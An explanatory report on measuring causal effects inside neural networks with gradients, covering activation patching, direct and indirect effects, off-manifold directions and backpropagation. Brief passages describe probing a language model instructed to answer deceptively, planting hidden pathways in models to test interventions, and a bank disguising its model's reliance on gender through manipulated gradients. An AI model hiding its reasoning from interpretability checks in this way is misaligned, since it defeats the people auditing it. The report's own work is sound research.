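# Measuring causal effects inside neural networks with gradients

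## What is a causal effect inside a neural network?

Gradient-based causal measurement is a family of techniques for working out what the internal parts of a neural network do. It belongs to interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The direct way to learn what a part does is to change it, run the network again and see how the output changes. But large networks have billions of parts, and testing them one at a time would take billions of runs. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each internal quantity, that measure how fast an output changes as that quantity changes by a tiny amount. The calculus that engineers use to train networks produces all these slopes at once. Much of the difficulty in the subject is that a slope may not accurately predict the effect of a larger change.

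### The network as a causal model

A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a score for every possible next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and then fixed for every input. The intermediate results are called activations, and the network computes them anew for each input. A neuron holds one activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its values from those of earlier layers. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A *component* is any internal part whose effect somebody measures: a neuron, a head, a weight, a direction in a layer (a fixed weighted mix of its neurons), or a feature that a second network has learned to pick out of the activations.

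A small neural network can be written as a short list of equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a minimal case: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are two layers of activations, and Y is the output. Each equation computes the quantity on the left from its direct causes on the right. Statisticians call such a system a structural causal model. The model also includes outside variables, whose values it takes as given. For a network, the outside variable is the input, and everything after it is computed without randomness. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states as a proposition that every feedforward network, in which information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, can be described this way.

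Epidemiologists usually have to infer causes from partial records, and an unmeasured factor can always undo the inference. A neural network has no unmeasured factors. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes it as a closed and controlled system, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) adds that an experimenter can read every variable at once and run long chains of interventions quickly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) points out that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a model, but in the form of weights and vectors that people cannot make sense of. Researchers still have to find, among billions of known equations, the few components that account for a given behaviour.

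### Why correlation is not enough

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why someone would want to measure causal effects inside a network. When a model refuses a user's request, the cause may have been an internal representation of toxicity or the mere mention of a demographic group. The refusal looks the same either way, but a model that reacts to toxicity is much more likely to keep refusing the right things in new situations than one that reacts to the names of groups.

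In the late 2010s, the usual tool for such questions was the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property (say, whether a statement is true) from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. Geiger, Lu and their co-authors built a network simple enough to check this by inspection. It takes three numbers i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the others a weight of zero. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet deleting that unit would not change any output.

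Trained networks show the same mismatch in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts objects in an image. The model splits the image into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing an object could predict the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate on such patches, but the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2.

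*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a language model. The researchers took a probe that detects truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 learned features by how strongly the probe weights them, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 of each ranking shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only by probe weight flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap shrank when the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other (12% against 8.5%). The probe's features therefore have some effect,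 but they are a poor guide to what drives the answer.

### Changing a component on purpose

The remedy is to act on the network instead of only observing it. Causal theory's notation for this is the do-operation. The expression do(a = 4) means replacing the equation that normally computes a with the constant 4, then recomputing everything that depends on a. Everything before a stays the same. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns against confusing this with conditioning, which means selecting the cases where a happened to equal 4. The causes of a will usually differ between those cases and the others.

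Measuring the effect also requires a metric, the single number whose change counts as the effect. For a question with two candidate answers, researchers often use the difference between the answers' logits, which are the raw scores a language model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this metric partly because it also detects components that work against the right answer, which the probability of that answer alone can miss.

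A finite intervention sets a component to a different value and reruns the rest of the network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual choices for this value: zero, the component's average over many inputs, its value on an input with added noise, or its value on another input. The choice matters because the result is the effect of that particular replacement.

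Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value on another input. In Zhang and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which they call the corrupted prompt, and the contrasting prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which they call the clean prompt. The experimenter runs the contrasting prompt and stores the activations, then runs the original prompt and records the metric, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The experimenter then runs the original prompt again with one component overwritten by its stored value. Suppose the metric is −3 on the Colosseum prompt and +5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and that patching one attention head raises the metric on the Colosseum prompt to +1. The head's patching effect is then 4, half of the full gap of 8. The difference between the stored value and the original one is the patch difference, δ.

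An infinitesimal intervention also changes the component, but by an amount ε that shrinks toward zero. We divide the resulting change in the metric by ε, and the limit as ε goes to zero is the derivative of the metric with respect to the component. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote the derivative in this form for input neurons, with the causal effect of a change of size ε as the numerator, assuming that the inputs do not cause one another.

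### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three equations:

a = 2x
b = a − 1
y = a · b

At x = 1.5 this gives a = 3, b = 2 and y = 6. The component is a and the metric is y. If we raise a by 0.1, b becomes 2.1 and y becomes 3.1 × 2.1 = 6.51, a rise of 0.51, or 5.1 per unit of a. Raising a by 0.01 gives 5.01 per unit. As the increase shrinks, this ratio approaches 5, which is the slope of y with respect to a.

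The slope has two sources because a is a factor in the product and also determines b. If we hold b at 2, then y = 2a, so the direct effect is a slope of 2. If we instead hold the factor a in the product at 3 and let only b respond, then y = 3b. Since b changes one for one with a, the indirect effect, which runs through b, is a slope of 3. The total effect is 2 + 3 = 5. Slopes in a smooth network always add like this because the network behaves like a linear one for tiny changes. In a linear model, as Pearl (2017) explains in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, the total effect is the sum over all paths from cause to outcome, and each path contributes the product of its coefficients. Here, the direct path contributes 2 and the path through b contributes 1 × 3 = 3.

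A finite intervention is less tidy. Setting a to 4 gives the following.

| Intervention | a in the product | b | y | Change in y | Change the slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: set a to 4, let b follow | 4 | 3 | 12 | +6 | +5 |
| Direct: set a to 4, hold b at 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | +2 | +2 |
| Indirect: keep a at 3, give b the value it would have if a were 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | +3 | +3 |

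The direct and indirect effects are 2 and 3, but the total is 6. The missing 1 appears only when both factors grow together, which neither partial experiment allows. These definitions come from Pearl (2013), a paper that dates from 2001. *Direct and Indirect Effects* shows that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear models but need not do so in nonlinear ones. In both cases, the total equals the indirect effect of a move minus the direct effect of the reverse move. Here, moving a back from 4 to 3 with b held at 3 takes y from 12 to 9, a direct effect of −3, so the total is 3 − (−3) = 6.

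Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause thrombosis. McGrath and colleagues reported something comparable in a language model in 2023. After they replaced the output of one attention layer, later layers changed their own outputs in a way that partly compensated, so the total effect was smaller than the layer's direct effect.

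Two groups use different names for the same quantity, apart from a sign convention. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the change in the metric when one sets a component to another value and lets everything downstream respond, while McGrath and colleagues call this the "total effect". The effect is indirect relative to the input, whose influence passes through the component, but total relative to the component, because it includes all of the component's influence. An unqualified "effect" of a component is best taken as the total effect, which is also what a gradient gives. In the toy network, standard software returns 5 for a, not 2.

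The toy network also shows that correlation can be misleading even when a component does affect the output. Setting b to 3 by intervention raises y from 6 to 9, a change of 3. In ordinary runs, b equals 3 only when a equals 4, and y is then 12. Comparing ordinary runs with b = 2 and b = 3 would therefore suggest that b changes y by 6, twice its real effect, because a drives both b and y.

All of these figures are for one input. At another input, x = 1, the value of a is 2 and the slope is 3 instead of 5. A claim about how a component behaves in general is therefore an average, and Asiaee argues that anyone who reports one should state which inputs and interventions it averages over.

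### The slope and the finite effect

Substituting b into the last equation gives y = a² − a, so moving a from 3 to 3 + δ changes y by 5δ + δ². The slope predicts the 5δ term, leaving an error of δ². For δ = 0.1, the slope predicts a change of 0.5 and the true change is 0.51. For δ = 1, it predicts 5 and the true change is 6. Setting a to zero, one of the most common finite interventions, means δ = −3. The slope then predicts that y will fall by 15, but y falls by only 6.

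People use the estimate anyway because finding the exact effect takes much more computation. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) notes that finding the exact effect of adding δ to each neuron would take a separate run of the network per neuron. Its method instead multiplies each neuron's derivative by δ, after modifying the gradient to make it more reliable. One backward pass supplies all the derivatives. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write the derivative as a causal effect, but they object to it as a measure of influence because it can be zero for an input that matters where the function is flat.

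Both sides of that disagreement are right, but about different quantities. The gradient gives the exact effect, per unit of change, of a tiny change from the network's present state. It gives only an estimate of the effect of a large change, which depends on how the network behaves all the way to the new value. In the toy network, 5 is the exact slope at a = 3, but it is off by 1 as the effect of setting a to 4.

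## Why can a very small change be measured without leaving the states a network normally visits?

Finite interventions often put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. In the toy network above, for example, b is 3 only when a is 4, so copying b = 3 into the run where a = 3 combines two ordinary values that no input produces together. The gradient involves no such combination, because we compute it at the natural state a = 3, b = 2. Statisticians have long faced a similar choice between large and small changes, and their work shows the advantage of small ones.

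### Shifting a dose slightly

Suppose a doctor wants to use past patients' records to learn how the dose of a drug affects recovery. The usual target is the average treatment effect, which is the average outcome if every patient received one dose minus the average outcome if every patient received another. Statisticians call an effect identified when the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Identifying the average treatment effect normally requires two assumptions. Ignorability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the dose a patient received is unrelated to how they would respond to any dose. Overlap means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving every dose. Real records often violate both. For example, if doctors never give a low dose to patients with severe symptoms, the records don't show how a low dose would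 affect those patients, and any estimate has to extrapolate from others.

Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, asked a smaller question: what happens on average if every patient's dose rises slightly from its present level? If T is a patient's actual dose and Y(t) the outcome under dose t, the incremental effect is the limit of

(E[Y(T + ε)] − E[Y(T)]) / ε

as ε shrinks to zero, where E is the average over all patients. Rothenhäusler and Yu proved that two weaker assumptions, together with some smoothness, are enough to identify it:

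- **Local overlap.** If patients with certain characteristics can receive dose t, then patients with the same characteristics can also receive doses slightly above and below t. They need not have any chance of receiving a very different dose.
- **Local ignorability.** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics and nearly the same dose, an unrecorded factor may be related to the dose or to the average outcome, but not to both.

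One of their examples shows the difference. Patients vary in a hidden factor H, which follows a standard bell curve with an average of zero. Those with positive H receive doses above the standard one (T > 0), and the others receive doses below it. The outcome is 2t for doses below 1, and 2t + (t − 1)H for higher doses. The patients who received dose 3 all have a positive H, about 0.8 on average, so their average outcome is 6 + 2 × 0.8 = 7.6. If the whole population received dose 3, H would average zero and the outcome would average 6. We can't learn this from the records, because no patient with a negative H ever received that dose. But the records do give the correct slope for the patients who received it. At dose 3 the recorded average rises by 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 per unit of dose, which is also how much those patients would gain, per unit, from a slightly higher dose.

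The incremental effect is still an average, so positive and negative slopes can cancel, as Zhang (2025) warns in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*. A treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half could have an incremental effect near zero. Gradients averaged over many prompts can cancel in the same way.

### From patients to activations

This applies to neural networks only by analogy. A network has no unmeasured factors, so every effect in it is identified, however large the change, and local ignorability has no real counterpart.

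Overlap matters in neural networks too, because training shapes a network's behaviour only through the inputs used in training. The network still returns a number for a combination of activations that no input produces, but training has not corrected that number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this argument about altered inputs, such as images with blurred or blanked-out regions, and describes the model's response to them as extrapolation. The patient who never receives a low dose corresponds to a state that the network never reaches. The effect of an infinitesimal intervention depends only on how the network behaves arbitrarily close to a natural state, just as the incremental effect depends only on doses close to those that patients received.

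### How finite interventions leave the natural states

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove geometrically that patching can leave the natural states even when every value in the patch is ordinary. Suppose that the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r, centred at (0, 0). The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = √2 · r from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. The paper proves more generally that patching coordinates always stays inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

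The researchers then tested for the same thing in practice with three methods on Llama-based language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations. The second replaces activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites them as a combination of a few learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a rotation of the activations until swapping one part of the rotated vector between two inputs changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. For all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

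Grant and colleagues call a divergence from the network's normal states harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, then adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to h doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. A pernicious divergence activates a "hidden pathway", which is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the layer's output could still mislead someone studying its individual weights.

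One example of a hidden pathway is a circuit with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. The circuit assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit's sum is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive on the natural states. On the class-B state (0, 0, 1, 0), it is −1. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), changes this state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third sum is now 0.5, and the other two units stay at zero. The answer changes to class A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of the third unit, which natural class-A inputs never activate.

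The damage may also go unnoticed. In an extended version of the circuit, the same patch produces the expected answer when a context variable is below 0.75, but a third answer, C, when it is higher. Without the patch, the circuit produces C only when that variable exceeds 1. Grant and colleagues tried to limit such problems by training DAS to keep altered activations close to natural ones. In a synthetic test, this reduced the distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

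### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore built their own into four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the versions of Pythia with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each pathway starts with ReLU units whose thresholds are slightly above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so the units are inactive on all of them. Some pathways write directly to the output, and others drive one or many of the model's existing neurons. The hardest version, called in-range, spreads its influence over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

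The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". For each successful intervention, they switched the planted pathway off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They then tested how well scores computed without access to the switch identify these cases. The table gives each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one (0.5 for guessing).

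| Score | Pathways that push single neurons outside their usual activity | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation, at the point of intervention | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Share of the decision lost when later neurons are held to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations toward nearby natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

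The obvious warning sign, distance from natural activations, often does worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while genuine successes often need larger changes. Checking the later layers works much better, but not reliably for in-range pathways. The high scores in the middle column are partly due to the test's design, because it checks for exactly the kind of activity those pathways create.

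DAS was especially good at finding the planted pathways. In models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%.

Liu and Chen also checked how common hidden pathways are in models that nobody has modified. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. They also ran a restricted DAS that could not use the main directions in the activations, to see whether it would succeed by some other route. In Pythia-6.9B, when the restriction excluded only one main component and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, none of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on such neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement did, although without a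 planted switch the researchers could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong. The same test caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the more visible planted pathways but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. The low rates are therefore good evidence against the more visible kind of hidden pathway on these simple tasks, but almost no evidence about the in-range kind.

### Why a silent unit has no slope

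A gradient at a natural state excludes all of these planted pathways. Let z be the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit, minus the unit's threshold, and suppose z is at most −m at every natural state, for some positive margin m. Suppose also that raising an earlier component by a small ε changes z by about sε, for some rate s. As long as ε is smaller than about m/|s|, z stays negative and the unit's output stays exactly zero. The effect through the unit, divided by ε, is then zero for every small enough ε, so its limit, which is the unit's contribution to the gradient, is also zero.

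For example, let z = −0.2 and s = 2, and let the metric rise by 3 for each unit of the ReLU's output. Raising the component by 0.05 brings z to −0.1, so the ReLU still outputs zero. Raising it by 0.5 brings z to 0.8, and the metric rises by 2.4 through a pathway that no natural input uses. The finite effect includes this increase, even though the gradient through this pathway is zero.

Every planted pathway in Liu and Chen's models begins with a unit whose margin is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of its natural input. So none of these pathways contributes to the gradient on a benchmark prompt, even the in-range ones that were hardest to detect. This follows from how Liu and Chen built the pathways, not from their experiments, which tested finite interventions.

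This argument works only if the gradient is taken at a state the network normally visits. DAS also uses gradients, but it computes them after swapping activations, when a hidden pathway may already be active. Path methods sum gradients at several points between the original value and its replacement, and can also pass through states the network doesn't normally visit.

At the class-B state in Grant and colleagues' circuit, the two units that normally detect class A are below their thresholds too, so the whole gradient is zero. It correctly leaves out the hidden pathway, but it also misses the genuine ones. The result also depends on how far the units are from their thresholds. At the circuit's class-A states, the third unit's sum is exactly zero, so an arbitrarily small change in the right direction activates it. The slope is different on the two sides of that point, and standard software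 returns zero.

The protection is weaker in the many language models that use smooth activation functions. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which multiplies its input z by the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Its slope is about 0.34 at z = −0.2, −0.012 at z = −3 and −0.000007 at z = −5. A margin of 0.2 therefore gives a GELU unit very little protection, although it is enough to make a ReLU unit's slope exactly zero. But a GELU unit at z = −0.2 still outputs about −0.08, and its slope measures a small influence that it does have at that natural state.

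### Effects that depend on the other components

Even without a hidden pathway, mixing values from two runs makes a patching effect harder to interpret. Copying b = 3 into the toy network's run with a = 3 has an effect of 3. The reverse swap, copying b = 2 into the run with a = 4, lowers y from 12 to 8, an effect of 4. Both experiments exchange the same two values of b, but b has more influence when a is larger. The difference of 1 is the same interaction that separated the total effect from the sum of the direct and indirect effects in the previous section.

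Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that patching in transformers generally involves such interactions, because information can always bypass the patched component. They prove that, in a smooth network, the interaction depends on the product of three quantities: the patch difference, the change in everything that bypasses the component, and the curvature between the states involved. Curvature is how fast the slope changes. In the toy network all three equal 1. If a and b each moved by 0.1, the interaction would be 0.01, compared with separate effects of 0.2 and 0.3. If the later layers are linear, there is no interaction, however large the changes are.

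The researchers tested this by ranking attention heads in language models twice, once by patching contrasting values into the clean run and once by patching clean values into the contrasting run. In GPT-2 small, the rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence, the correlation was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. One head in GPT-2 small that copies the correct name had an effect of 2.58 in the contrasting run but 0.29 in the clean run.

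Interactions between groups of heads can reverse the sign of an effect. In GPT-2 small, 26 heads are known to perform the name task. Replacing their outputs with their values from the contrasting prompt lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads raise the preference for the right name when the 26 have their normal outputs, but lower it when those outputs are replaced.

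A component's effect still depends on the other components when measured with a gradient. In the toy network, the slope with respect to b is 3 in one run and 4 in the other. But each slope is measured at a single natural state, with every component at the value it had in that run, whereas a patching effect depends partly on a mixture of the two runs.

### A natural point, but perhaps not a natural direction

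The protection has a gap. The gradient is taken at a natural point, but changing one component alone may be an unnatural direction to move in, however small the step. Consider three functions of two activations, x₁ and x₂, that happen to be equal on every input:

| Function | Value at x₁ = x₂ = 3 | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ | Slope when both rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
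| x₂ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100x₁ − 99x₂ | 3 | 100 | −99 | 1 |

These functions give the same output on every natural input and have the same slope along the data, where both activations rise together. But their slope in x₁ alone is 1, 0 or 100, depending on the function. What Rothenhäusler and Yu call local overlap fails here, because once we fix x₂, no natural input gives even a slightly different x₁. Researchers often describe natural states as lying on a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. On-manifold directions run along this surface, and off-manifold directions leave it.

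Ordinary training can leave arbitrary slopes in the off-manifold directions. Suppose a linear unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and starts with weights 0.7 and −0.4. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The weights must add up to 1 to produce the right output, so training adds 0.35 to each, bringing them to 1.05 and −0.05. Their difference is still 1.1. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would gradually shrink this difference. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for small networks whose data lie in a flat subspace. The weights in directions outside the subspace keep their initial values, and the gradients there can be large, especially when the data occupy few dimensions.

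Someone could also choose these slopes deliberately. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds taxes paid, which are always 0.4 times income, as another input. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because the expression in brackets is always zero. The gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks almost irrelevant. The researchers prove that if the data occupy few of the available dimensions, then under mild conditions any classifier can be replaced with one that behaves identically on the data but has almost any chosen gradient.

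The proposed remedy is to project the gradient onto the manifold, keeping only the part that points along it. In the bank example, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, both before and after the manipulation. In practice, one must first estimate the manifold, and errors in the estimate carry over into the result.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the manifold in image classifiers that nobody had manipulated. For one dataset, they generated images of handwritten digits from 10 underlying variables, so they knew exactly which 10 directions, out of 1,024 pixel dimensions, lay along the manifold. A random vector would have about 10% of its length in those directions. On all six datasets, a larger share of the gradient lay along the manifold than would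 be expected of a random vector, but the share was smaller than for the three other gradient-based methods they tested. They also showed that a network can perform well on new images without its gradients aligning with the manifold.

Those results concern inputs, while this report is mostly about internal components. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes a very similar argument about the activations of language models. Experiments with larger changes also suggest that the distinction matters for activations. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to shift a language model's predictions toward a chosen distribution of numbers. Moving the activations in a straight line pushed the predictions away from any distribution of the intended form, while following the curve of natural activations kept them much closer to the target.

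An off-manifold slope still measures a real causal effect. In a network that computes 100x₁ − 99x₂, raising x₁ alone by 0.01 raises the output by 1. This does not mean that x₁ accounts for a hundred times more of the output's natural variation than it would in a network that simply outputs x₁. For questions about natural variation, the relevant slope is along a direction in which natural states differ.

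However, projection is not always the right choice. It assigns 0.5 to each activation for all three functions in the table, so it removes the difference between a network that uses x₁ and one that uses x₂. Finding out which activation the network uses, or what will happen if x₁ and x₂ ever differ, requires the separate slopes.

The problem affects attribution patching, which multiplies each component's slope by its patch difference. Suppose the original input gives x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the contrasting input gives x₁ = x₂ = 2. For the third function, the estimates are +100 for x₁ and −99 for x₂. Each is exact for patching that activation alone, and their sum, 1, is exact for patching both. But patching either one alone puts the network in a state that no input produces. A researcher who ranked components by these scores would place both near the top, even though the output changes by only 1 between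 the two inputs.

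## How does one gradient call give the effect of every component?

The networks in the earlier examples were small enough to differentiate by hand, but a language model has far too many components for that. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in a single run of Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token. One gradient call returns the slopes for all of these activations. It consists of a forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and a backward pass, and takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs.

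### Nudging one component at a time

In the first section, we measured a slope by raising one component by a small step h and dividing the change in the metric by h. The result is a finite difference. Measuring the slopes of n components this way takes n + 1 runs, one with no change and one for each component, so the Chinchilla prompt would need 2.7 billion runs.

Choosing the step size h is a second problem. If h is too large, the metric's curvature between the two measurements makes the ratio differ from the true slope. This difference is called truncation error. If h is too small, the two values of the metric agree in nearly all their digits, so subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. The table shows both errors in the toy network, where y = a · b, b = a − 1 and the true slope at a = 3 is 5. The last column assumes a computer that rounds y to two decimal places.

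| Step h | Exact y after the step | Slope from exact y | Slope from rounded y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.51 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.0501 | 5.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 6.005001 | 5.001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 6.00050001 | 5.0001 | 0 |

Rounding this coarse is realistic. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, that keeps only two or three significant digits.

Dividing the difference between measurements at a + h and a − h by 2h removes most of the truncation error, but takes two runs per component. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues consider the number of runs the main obstacle, since neural networks tolerate small errors fairly well (*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, 2015).

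### Working backwards from the output

Reverse-mode differentiation, which machine learning researchers know as backpropagation, avoids both problems. It applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the network, so it needs no step size. The forward pass runs the network and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass then starts at the metric and moves toward the input, working out each quantity's sensitivity, which is another name for the slope of the metric with respect to it. To find the sensitivity of a quantity v, it looks at every later quantity u that uses v directly, and adds up

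(sensitivity of u) × (slope of u with respect to v).

To include weights in the example, we can write the toy network as a = w · x, b = a + c and y = a · b, with w = 2 and c = −1. At x = 1.5, the forward pass stores a = 3, b = 2 and y = 6. The backward pass has four steps:

1. The sensitivity of y, the metric itself, is 1.
2. In y = a · b, raising b by one unit raises y by a, so the sensitivity of b is 3. Raising a by one unit raises y by b, so a receives 2.
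3. In b = a + c, b rises one for one with both a and c. The sensitivity of c is therefore 3, and a receives another 3, for a total of 5.
4. In a = w · x, the slope with respect to w is x and the slope with respect to x is w. The sensitivity of w is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, and that of x is 5 × 2 = 10.

The 2 and the 3 added at a are the direct and indirect effects from the first section. Step 4 needs their total, which is always ready by then because we work backwards and everything that uses a comes later in the network.

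One could also find the slope by listing every path from a component to the output, multiplying the slopes along each path and adding the products. Griewank (2012) notes in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that this work typically grows exponentially with the depth of the computation. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, and a signal can pass through each block or bypass it. That makes 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, paths from the first layer to the last. The backward pass avoids listing them by adding the contributions from later quantities into one number at each quantity. It then uses that number in place of the separate paths when it computes slopes for earlier quantities.

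Researchers in several fields discovered the method independently. According to Griewank, the Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa thought of it in a Copenhagen park in 1970, while studying rounding errors. He wanted to know how a small error in each intermediate result would affect the final answer. Measuring the effect of an infinitesimal intervention on every component is a very similar problem.

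### The cheap gradient principle

The backward pass does only a small, fixed amount of computation for each operation in the forward pass. For a multiplication, it needs two further multiplications and at most two additions, as in step 2 above. Its total computation is therefore at most a constant multiple of the forward pass's, however many components there are, a result known as the cheap gradient principle.

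Baur and Strassen proved in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (1983) that computing a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, together with all its partial derivatives, takes at most four times as many operations as computing the function alone. Networks also use other functions, such as exponentials. For these more general computations, Baydin and colleagues cite a 2008 textbook by Griewank and Walther for a ratio of operations that is guaranteed to be below 6 and is typically 2 to 3.

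A product of n numbers, x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ, shows how one gradient call saves computation. The slope with respect to each number is the product of all the others. For n = 1,000, computing the slopes separately takes 998 multiplications each, or 998,000 in all. Griewank (2014) applies the reverse method to this product in *On Automatic Differentiation and Algorithmic Linearization*. The forward pass multiplies the numbers one at a time and stores each partial product. The backward pass then uses two multiplications per number, so all 1,000 slopes take about 2,000 multiplications, in addition to about 1,000 in the forward pass.

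Baydin and colleagues timed the methods on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With 8 variables, finite differences took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula once, and reverse mode took 2.2 times as long. With 50 variables, finite differences took 28.6 times as long, but reverse mode took only 2.0 times as long.

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying activations by weight matrices. For each such multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two of about the same size. One combines the sensitivities of the layer's outputs with the weights to get the sensitivities of its inputs. The other combines the output sensitivities with the stored inputs to get the sensitivities of the weights. A backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient call, which runs both, takes about as much as three forward passes. A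 researcher who only needs the sensitivities of activations can skip the second multiplication, which reduces the total to about two forward passes.

### The price in memory

The backward pass saves computation but uses more memory. Step 2 in the toy example needed the values a = 3 and b = 2, so the forward pass had to keep them. In an ordinary run, a computer can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. For a gradient call, it has to keep them until the backward pass reaches that layer, so memory use grows with the number of operations.

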